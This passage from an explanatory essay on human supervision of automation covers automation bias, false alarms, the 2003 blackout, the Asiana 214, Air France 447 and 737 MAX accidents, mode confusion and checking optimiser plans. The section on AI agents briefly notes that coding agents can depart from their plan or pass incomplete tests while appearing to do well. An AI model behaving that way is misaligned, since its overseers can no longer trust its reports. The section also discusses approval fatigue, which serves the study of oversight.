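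The best-known account of how automation affects performance is the *lumberjack effect*, in which more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the effect on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the measured result. A value of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

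| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results behind these averages varied a lot. Only five of the nine experiments on failure found that more automation made performance worse. The effect looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action, where the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This suggests that people recover better if they have been making the choices themselves. However, judging by the individual results, the −0.90 seems to be based on only two experiments, both by members of the team.

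Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks, so the results may not predict how trained crews behave in a control room. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one do not carry over to the other. They then tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and performance after a failure did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

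Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment, which guided the crews through procedures, never failed. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, and a working aid might well help people deal with that. To measure awareness, operators were asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that without knowing what the readings are. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their answer, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

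The nuclear experiment is evidence that automating procedures need not make crews worse at handling faults in the plant. It provides little evidence about what happens when the procedure system itself gives wrong guidance. For that case, evidence from realistic work is still too limited to settle the dispute. Laboratory experiments also usually include several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and detect later ones better, so these experiments may understate how badly an operator would handle her first failure in years.

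Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation can be safer. Suppose one system fails ten times a year and its operators recover in 95% of cases, while a more automated one fails once a year and its operators recover in 60%. The first has an accident every two years on average, and the second every two and a half. The more automated system is safer as long as its operators recover more than half the time.

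More automation may also reduce differences in performance between operators. Balfe et al. found in *Impact of Automation* that workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

### The two errors of automation bias

A machine that keeps running and gives wrong output is more likely to mislead its operator than one that stops completely, because a complete stop is relatively easy to notice. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output, or on its silence, despite available evidence that it is wrong. It produces two kinds of error.

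In an *error of commission*, the operator acts on wrong advice. A controller might send an aircraft down to 35,000 feet because the software recommends it, even though her screen shows another aircraft in the way. Some physicians in the dermatology experiment made this error when they abandoned a right answer after CORA gave a wrong one.

In an *error of omission*, the operator does nothing because the machine has not alerted her. For example, an air traffic controller may fail to act on two aircraft converging in plain view because no warning appears. If the display had hidden one of the aircraft, her inaction would not have been due to bias, because she would have had no evidence to overlook.

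People do not always make omission errors. Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, and the pilots still remarked on 47 of the 48 faults. But the pilots knew they were in an experiment and may have been watching for faults.

Catching what a machine misses takes more work than catching its wrong advice. An operator can catch wrong advice by checking the machine whenever it gives any, but to catch what it misses, she also has to check when it gives no advice, which may be nearly all the time. She would then be doing the whole task herself as well as supervising the machine. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload.

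AI may make automation bias stronger. According to Macnamara (2026), researchers first identified the bias in rudimentary systems with fixed rules that gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to their inputs, and many imitate expert knowledge and judgment. Macnamara suggests that people may therefore favour information from an AI over that from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. The AI may also affect what they pay attention to without their noticing.

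### Why most alarms can be false

Since people cannot watch a quiet display for long, they depend on alarms. But an accurate alarm can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, if the fault it looks for is rare. Consider software that checks a pump for a fault present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

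| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. In symbols,

P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because the software has 999 chances to give a false alarm for every chance to give a real one. Detecting every fault instead of 99% of them would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

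If the software checks the pump once a minute, an operator will hear about 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift and a real one roughly every second shift. Investigating them all, at five minutes each, would take two hours of each shift. This would still be worthwhile if missing a fault cost more than about 51 times as much as an investigation. But her experience would lead her to think it wasn't. The chance that 50 alarms in a row are all false is more than one in three, and each one she ignores appears to confirm that she was right to ignore it.

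Once the operator starts ignoring alarms, the software's accuracy is no longer the accuracy of the two together. If the software detects 99% of faults and she investigates a random half of its alarms, they catch 49.5% of faults. A less sensitive setting could do better. Suppose the software detects only 90% of faults but gives false alarms in 0.5% of sound cases. She would then hear about 590 alarms per 100,000 checks, about 15% of them real, and would catch 90% of the faults if she investigated every alarm.

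When the same software raises no alarm, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 95,000. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt each alarm and to relax when there is none. Relaxing is dangerous if the alarm system itself stops working, because it will then stay silent even when there is a fault.

### The alarm that failed in August 2003

Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system was not working properly, and suggested that some plants might need alarms on their alarms. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no such alarm. On 14 August 2003, a fault in its control software stopped all its alarms without its operators knowing. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

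The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail, and the system automatically pages FirstEnergy's computer staff |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, telephones about a line that has briefly disconnected |
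| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the backup takes over the same frozen program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line disconnects for good after touching a tree |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

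The blackout began soon after 16:10, nearly two hours after the last valid alarm.

The operators' mistake fits the definition of an error of omission, because most of the information they needed was still available. Apart from the alarms, the control system generally continued to collect valid data. But the operators would have had to search repeatedly through many separate screens to find a disconnected line, and nobody had told them that they needed to. A screen that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling with the pens fixed at their last valid reading, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

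People outside the control room also telephoned with warnings. When AEP called about the line between Star and South Canton, the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. This was reasonable if he assumed that the alarms worked, since a working alarm seldom misses such an event. But that assumption becomes harder to justify with each new report that has no matching alarm. If a working system misses 1% of disconnections independently, it will miss two in a row once in 10,000 times, while a dead system will miss every one. Even an operator who had put the chance of a dead alarm system at only 1 in 1,000 should, after two such reports, have considered a dead system about ten times as likely as two separate misses, provided the callers were right.

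Automatic pages alerted the computer staff to a fault but did not go to the operators running the grid. The staff restarted the server and saw that the expected programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. FirstEnergy says the staff did not know the alarms had failed until 15:42. They then discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state and they would have had even less information while the system was down.

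The regional grid coordinator, MISO, was also watching and might have noticed the disconnections. Its system registered them as changes to individual circuit breakers, so its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. At about 15:00, its analysis software also listed several hundred possible violations of safe limits, and this excess of warnings had much the same effect as the lack of any in the other control room.

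NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body responsible for grid reliability, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. The record supports this. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, trees had grown too close to its lines, and it did not routinely study whether the grid could survive the loss of another line. With working alarms, the operators would have known about the first disconnection an hour before the blackout, but the trees would still have been too close to the lines.

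### Skill loss and over-reliance among users of AI

Many people who use AI for their own work now also supervise it. An *AI agent*, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may edit files, run software or send messages, and ask its user to approve some of these actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Theirs is a position paper that reviews other people's studies.

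One problem they describe is *approval fatigue*, in which users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. The alarm calculation helps explain it. If an agent asks before every action and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, then 99.9% of its requests are harmless, compared with 98% of the alarms in the pump example. Because a request appears every time, it also doesn't help the user identify the harmful action.

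Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. These programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete. Either can happen while the agent appears to be doing well.

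These are examples of over-reliance, which is different from skill loss. A person can accept a wrong answer on her first day with an AI while still being able to find the right one. To show that she has lost a skill, researchers would have to test her without the AI before and after a period of using it, and compare her with someone who had not used it. Mitchell and colleagues review reports of declining critical thinking, vigilance and professional skill, and describe the evidence on agents in particular as still emerging. Studies of over-reliance cannot establish their strongest claim, that supervising an agent makes people worse supervisors.

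PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports experiments in which researchers made a similar distinction between *cognitive offloading*, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to help her own reasoning, and *cognitive surrender*, in which she adopts the AI's judgment as her own. Their first study had 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online. An operator who surrenders her judgment may not get the practice that Bainbridge thought necessary, but a short experiment cannot show how much ability she loses over several years.

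Records of ordinary use suggest that people seldom argue with an AI's answers. In *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic rated conversations with its model Claude for signs such as dependence on the AI or treating it as a definitive authority. According to The Decoder, users asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answers without objection. Such records cannot show whether users checked the answers elsewhere or had good reason to agree.

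The risk is probably greatest for beginners. The 747 pilots had all learned to navigate without a computer, and many experienced programmers learned to write code before AI could do it for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the understanding they need to supervise it. Beginners may also have fewer people to learn from. In a study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that some collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with AI.

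Poor supervision could also affect the AI. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this training could reinforce careless oversight. If a tired user approves a harmful action and her approval becomes training data, the next version of the agent may be more likely to repeat the action.

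## Automation surprises

An alert, well-practised operator can still be wrong about what the automation is doing. Suppose a pilot sets an airliner to climb at 3,000 feet a minute. The climb is too steep for the thrust available, so the aircraft slows down. The autopilot then switches from holding the climb rate to holding the airspeed, and a short label on the display changes. If the pilot doesn't read the label, she still expects 3,000 feet a minute until the climb slackens.

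An *automation surprise* is machine behaviour that the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The machine changes state, but the display shows the change weakly or not at all, so the operator still expects the old behaviour. The operator discovers the mismatch only from what the aircraft, plant or network does next, and by then there may be little time to find the cause.

### Modes and mode errors

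A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine responds to an input or what it does by itself. On one airliner of the early 1990s, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. The display showed a descent of 2,500 feet a minute in almost the same way as a descent of 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who entered that angle in vertical speed mode would descend almost four times as fast as intended.

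A *mode error* occurs when an operator takes an action that is right for one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, classes it as a joint breakdown of person and machine. It requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Aircraft automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or crosses a safety limit. Researchers use the term *indirect mode change* for a change that the operator did not command.

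Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an automation surprise that contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by descending. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they entered a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did not know he was that close when he entered a lower altitude. The crew discovered the mode only 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

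### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out how common such surprises were. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only about 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been the most likely to reply, so the percentages are less informative than the incidents the pilots described.

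There were 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most involved the switch from holding a vertical speed to holding an airspeed. In another report, the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000 and they did not enter the new altitude in the flight computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

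Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots one at a time in a simulator, on an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for it. Routine tasks, such as changing the route, gave difficulty to fewer than six pilots. Questions about unusual situations and the system's next move went much worse:

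| Task or question | Fully correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Name both main mode labels that appear during take-off | 5 |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Give all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds speed in one type of descent | 9 |

The first task shows how a gap in pilots' knowledge could become dangerous. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Four others did, one of them only because he thought it was standard procedure.

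Some pilots could explain afterwards how the autothrottle worked but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. A written test would have missed this problem. However, the pilots only described what they would do. Two said they would have held the levers back by hand, which might have worked.

Experience helped pilots operate the system. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed clearly on only three of the test tasks. Some tasks, such as abandoning a take-off at 40 knots, rarely come up in ordinary flights, so even pilots with years of experience have had little practice at them.

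Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in a full simulation of the newer, more automated Airbus A320. Pilots of the A320 also had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because its automation did more on its own.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a later experiment, in which ten captains and ten first officers flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 while researchers recorded where they looked and deliberately changed some mode labels to see who would notice. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings much more than the mode labels, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator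 awareness*, therefore warn that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it.

Watching the basic readings is sensible because they show whether the aircraft is flying safely now. The mode label also matters because it can show that a safe speed is about to change.

### Asiana 214: a mode that did not hold speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just before the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The weather was clear and the pilots were landing by sight. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the plane came in too high and the pilot at the controls tried to descend faster.

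| What the pilots did | Purpose | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" | Descend faster | Started a climb, because the aircraft was below its selected altitude |
| The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Stop the climb and descend | Put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed |
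| The second pilot, who was monitoring, used the flight director switches but never had both off at once | Follow an informal airline practice | Left the autothrottle in HOLD |

According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, the selected altitude was 3,000 feet, which had been set in case the crew abandoned the landing. The pilot flying did not expect the aircraft to climb, but he noticed the climb and corrected it. His correction caused a second mode change, which none of the three pilots watching the approach noticed.

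At 500 feet the airspeed was falling through 137 knots, the correct speed for landing, so a pilot who glanced at it then would have seen nothing wrong. But the idle thrust and a descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute, instead of about 700, were signs that the approach was going badly. At that rate the aircraft was 25 seconds from the ground. The crew became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer do so.

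According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same moment during the third step. The aircraft had a low-airspeed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight.

The board named the crew's handling and poor monitoring of the approach as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and the poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) distinguishes two explanations of such events: one compares an individual's thinking with what they should have known and noticed, and the other looks at how people, together with their equipment, make sense of a situation.

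The evidence from San Francisco partly supports both explanations. The pilot flying had misunderstood the system, and better training could have corrected that. But Sarter and Woods had found similar gaps in most of the pilots they tested 20 years earlier, on another Boeing aircraft, so one pilot's ignorance is an incomplete explanation. The board recommended both simpler automation and better training.

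### Air France 447: a sudden handover with confusing cues

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in its final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automation disconnected rather than taking a wrong action, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting.

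| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect; the pilot flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the warning stops after 54 seconds, although the aircraft is still stalled |
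| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This aircraft normally had automatic protection against stalling, but the computers had switched it off when the speed readings disagreed.

The flight computers had detected the disagreement, but the crew received no message about it. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the messages changed quickly as new ones took priority. The pilots had to work out the common cause while controlling the aircraft. One of them recognised that the speeds were wrong, but the crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

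The flight directors were also misleading. Their green steering bars disappeared and came back several times without anyone touching them. The BEA reasons that their return would have made them look trustworthy, and that they may have been guiding the pilot in the wrong direction for a stall. The bars could also come back in a different mode, which the pilots could learn only by reading a label.

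The stall warning stopped whenever the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so his action seemed to have caused it. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was wrong but seemed to work because the warning stopped.

This reversal probably did not decide the outcome, because the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned. The first minute mattered more. The stall warning was working then, but the crew did not react to it. Another crew might well have done the same, because crews in earlier incidents with false airspeeds had tended to dismiss the warning as spurious, and pilots had almost no training with it at high altitude.

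### The 737 MAX and automation that is wrong, strong and silent

The automation on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting when it should have stopped. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose if the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too far. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led it to push down the noses of two aircraft that were flying normally, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

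MCAS could run for about 10 seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later, and it could repeat this cycle as long as the sensor reading stayed high. It moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could move it back with their electric switches. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. An alert that should have warned pilots when the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

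After the first accident, a new procedure required pilots to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The Ethiopian aircraft was by then flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel against the force of the air. Their remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The procedure was therefore inadequate for the situation that MCAS had created.

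Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, treat these accidents as examples of a general risk. They call a machine *literal-minded* if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Norbert Wiener described this danger in 1950. Such a machine is wrong when its action suits the model but not the situation, strong when it has the authority to carry out that action, and silent when people cannot see what it is doing or why.

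The three properties have different remedies. A second sensor makes a wrong action less likely, a limit on repeated activation weakens it, and a clear message makes it easier to stop. MCAS had none of these protections, and any one of them might have saved the aircraft.

Some engineers attribute the accidents to an ordinary design mistake, because comparing two sensors is standard practice. If each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 10 billion. But sensors can fail from the same cause, as the airspeed probes on Air France 447 probably did when they iced over.

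A system that compares sensors also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. When the Airbus computers detected a disagreement, they disconnected the autopilot, much as a cautious design might have shut off MCAS. This prevented a strong wrong action, but the pilots had to take over without knowing why. Shutting off MCAS silently might have been harmless because pilots would rarely have needed it, whereas when an autopilot shuts off, someone has to take over all of the flying.

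### Finding surprises before an accident

Engineers can detect some mode problems through formal analysis. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe mode confusion as a discrepancy between the machine's actual state and the operator's mental model of it. An engineer can represent both as sets of states with rules for moving between them. In *model checking*, a program then searches every combination of the two that can arise for one that breaks a safety requirement.

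In a simplified version of the Asiana case, the requirement is that the automation is holding the speed whenever the pilot believes it is. The only rule in the pilot's model is that speed control stays on until he switches it off.

| Event | What controls speed | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The autothrottle, by changing thrust | The automation holds the speed |
| Select "flight level change" | The autopilot, by raising or lowering the nose | The automation holds the speed |
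| Disconnect the autopilot and pull the levers to idle | Nothing, because the autothrottle is in HOLD | The automation holds the speed |

The last row breaks the requirement, and the program would report the two events that lead to it. The designer could then change the machine so that the autothrottle takes over again when the speed falls too low, or training could add a rule about HOLD to the pilot's model. Running the check again would show whether the change works and whether it creates a new problem.

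The method is exhaustive because it examines every combination of machine state and belief rather than every possible flight. With 20 machine states, five beliefs and ten possible events, there are at most 100 combinations and 1,000 steps between them, whereas there are 100 million different sequences of eight events. Real cockpits are harder to check, since ten subsystems with five modes each already have almost 10 million joint states.

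Wang and Pinto list the design flaws that Nancy Leveson and colleagues associated with mode confusion, including indirect mode changes, missing feedback, displays that users misinterpret, and a machine that behaves the same way in all modes except one or two. An engineer can search a design for some of these without modelling the operator. For example, a program can list every event that triggers a particular mode and mark those that the pilot did not intend as a command. This kind of search could have found the 200-foot rule in the Bangalore aircraft.

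The operator's model is the weakest part of the method, because extracting an accurate one from a real person is still difficult. Judith Crow and colleagues proposed starting with questionnaires and refining the result until it is the smallest mental model that is still safe. In the example above, that model must include HOLD but need not distinguish the two ways the automation holds speed. Instructors would then know the minimum that pilots must learn.

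A model can also overestimate how well the display informs the pilot. If it assumes that the pilot's belief changes whenever a label does, the check will pass a design that real pilots misread. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) makes the general point that a signal's presence does not guarantee that people will perceive or understand it. An engineer can allow for this by letting the modelled pilot miss any label, although the program may then report so many possible confusions that someone has to judge which are likely.

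Researchers have also applied formal logics of knowledge and belief to the Air France 447 accident. One analysis reproduced the finding that the pilots had stopped believing their displays. Another represented a pilot who does not know the aircraft's state and is unaware of this. Because investigators had already explained the accident, these analyses show that the logics can express such a failure, but not that they would have predicted this one.

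### When the best plan suddenly changes

An optimiser can surprise its operator without changing mode, even if its data are correct and its display is clear. In the railway junction example, suppose the express still has 200 passengers but the stopping train has 299. Sending the express first causes 2,990 passenger-minutes of delay, and sending the stopping train first causes 3,000, so the optimiser sends the express first. If two more people board the stopping train, the figures become 3,010 and 3,000, and the optimiser reverses the order.

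The objective value of the best plan has risen by only 10 passenger-minutes, or 0.3%. Objective values usually change gradually as the data change, but the plan can change abruptly because the optimiser has to choose one order or the other. In a large network, two plans with almost equal values may have hardly anything in common. If plan A has a value of 100.0 and plan B has a value of 100.1, an update that adds 0.2 to A's value makes B the best plan, and 40 trains may get new departure times. A dispatcher who sees this after a trivial change in the forecast may reasonably suspect a fault.

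Frequent updates make the problem worse. Suppose the software recalculates the plan every hour, and forecast errors add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the estimated cost difference between the two plans. Plan B will look cheaper in 42% of runs, and the software will replace the whole plan at nearly half of the updates, or about 12 times a day. If plan A is actually cheaper throughout, the switching raises the average cost by only 0.04, not counting the effort of telling drivers and stations about the changes.

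The usual remedy is to charge the optimiser for changing the plan:

minimise c(x) + λ · N(x, x₀)

Here c(x) is the cost of plan x, x₀ is the current plan, N is the number of trains whose times differ between x and x₀, and λ is the penalty for each change. With λ at 0.05, replacing A with B changes the times of 40 trains and adds 2.0 to B's score. The software will now keep A unless c(B) is more than 2.0 below c(A), so errors of the size in this example will almost never cause a switch.

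The switching charge, 2.0 here, is also the most the operator can lose at any one update by keeping the current plan instead of the cheapest one. But that loss can recur. If a lasting change in demand makes B 1.5 an hour cheaper, the software will keep the old plan indefinitely and lose 15 over ten hours to avoid a single disruption worth 2.0.

A better rule compares the cost of switching once with the total savings over the period the new conditions are likely to last. A saving of 1.5 an hour justifies a switching cost of 2.0 after 80 minutes, while a saving of 0.1 an hour would have to last 20 hours. The rule requires an estimate of how long the new conditions will last, which may be the least certain number in the calculation. A simpler alternative is to fix the next two hours of the timetable and let the software change only what comes later. That protects staff who have already started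 work on the plan, but it blocks a good change when a train breaks down, unless the dispatcher can lift the restriction.

If λ reflects the disruption and work a change causes, it corrects the objective instead of distorting it. The objective for Boston's school timetable left out the disruption to families, and the objective for a rail timetable can likewise leave out the work of briefing every crew again. However, the penalty makes the result depend on history. Given identical forecasts on two mornings, the software may keep plan A on one and plan B on the other because different plans were in force the night before. A dispatcher who compares the two mornings will find nothing in the current data to explain the difference.

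## What a supervisor can and cannot check

When an optimiser moves 40 trains after a small change in the forecast, the dispatcher has to work out whether the new timetable is an improvement or a fault. Bainbridge thought a supervisor in this position may face "an impossible task". Her reason would apply even to an expert who is paying full attention, because it doesn't depend on faded skills or automation bias.

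### Bainbridge's argument step by step

1. If people can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person can, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more precisely.
2. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
3. She can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions seem acceptable.
4. But the company uses the computer because human judgment is not good enough for these decisions.
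5. When she and the computer disagree, she has no good basis for deciding which of them is right.

Bainbridge's argument applies only when software is used because human judgment is inadequate, which is not always the case. A warehouse may use software because it needs a plan in two seconds and a human planner needs an hour. The planner's judgment is still sound, so she can check some of the plans afterwards. The argument is strongest where software finds plans that no person would have found.

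Her remedy was to have the computer use methods and criteria that operators can follow, at a rate they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, operators who disagree with a decision cannot trace the computer's steps to see how far they agree.

In the junction example, without the freight driver's deadline, passenger delay is always lowest when the trains cross in order of passengers per minute of crossing time, from most to fewest. The stopping train has 26.7, the express 20 and the freight train none. Even with 20 trains, a dispatcher could check the order by comparing each train with the next. But if the freight train has to enter the detour by 8:20, the order this rule gives misses the deadline. Software can search for the best order that meets it, but the dispatcher can no longer check that order just by comparing each train with the next.

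### Checking a plan without repeating the search

Bainbridge's conclusion follows only if checking a decision is about as hard as making it. For many optimisation problems, checking is much easier.

In the *knapsack problem*, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose a delivery drone can carry 10 units of weight, and four items are waiting:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
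|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 3 | 16.7 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The optimiser recommends D and B, worth 90. A supervisor can confirm that they fit by adding their weights, which total 7. Checking whether a better choice exists is harder, because although four items allow only 16 combinations, 50 would allow more than 10¹⁵.

A supervisor can calculate an upper limit on a load's value by pretending that items can be cut into fractions. To get the best load under this rule, the supervisor adds the items with the most value per unit of weight first. This gives all of D, all of B and half of C, worth 50 + 40 + 15 = 105. Loads of whole items are still allowed under this looser rule, so none can be worth more than 105.

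She can confirm that figure without knowing how the software found it. She splits each item's value into 5 for every unit of weight plus a remainder, which is 35 for D, 20 for B, 0 for C and −15 for A. No load weighs more than 10, so the weight part is at most 50. The remainders add up to at most 35 + 20 = 55, so the total cannot exceed 105. Choosing the number 5 takes some skill, but she needs none to check the sum, which would take only one pass through the list even with 1,000 items.

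The recommended load is therefore worth at least 86% of the best possible one. In this small case, she can also prove that no load is better. Without B, the other three items are worth 90 in total, and without D they are worth 80, so any load worth more than 90 must contain both. Loading B and D leaves 3 units of capacity, which is too little for either A or C.

For a large problem, proving that a timetable is the best possible may take millions of steps, which a second program would have to check. A supervisor may not need a complete proof. If the software can prove that its timetable is within 1% of the best possible, she knows that a longer search could improve it only slightly. She can therefore verify a plan that she could never have found herself, as long as the software supplies the proof with it.

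### What the proof leaves out

These checks take the values, weights and limits as given. If any of them is wrong, the arithmetic still works.

| The truth about the delivery | What is wrong with sending D and B | Best load |
|---|---|---|
| B is worth 25, not 40 | It is worth only 75 | D and C, worth 80 |
| B weighs 8, not 4 | It is over the weight limit | D and C, worth 80 |
| The drone can carry 12, not 10 | It leaves room for A | D, B and A, worth 100 |
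| D and B are chemicals that must not travel together | It is dangerous | D and C, worth 80 |

People often have the knowledge to catch such errors. A loader who picks up B may notice that it is too heavy, and some car parts merchants had information about demand for new products that the software lacked. A person who cannot compare 10¹⁵ loads may still be the only one who knows that two of the items are dangerous together. Bainbridge's argument does not allow for this, because it treats human judgment as a single ability that is either adequate or not.

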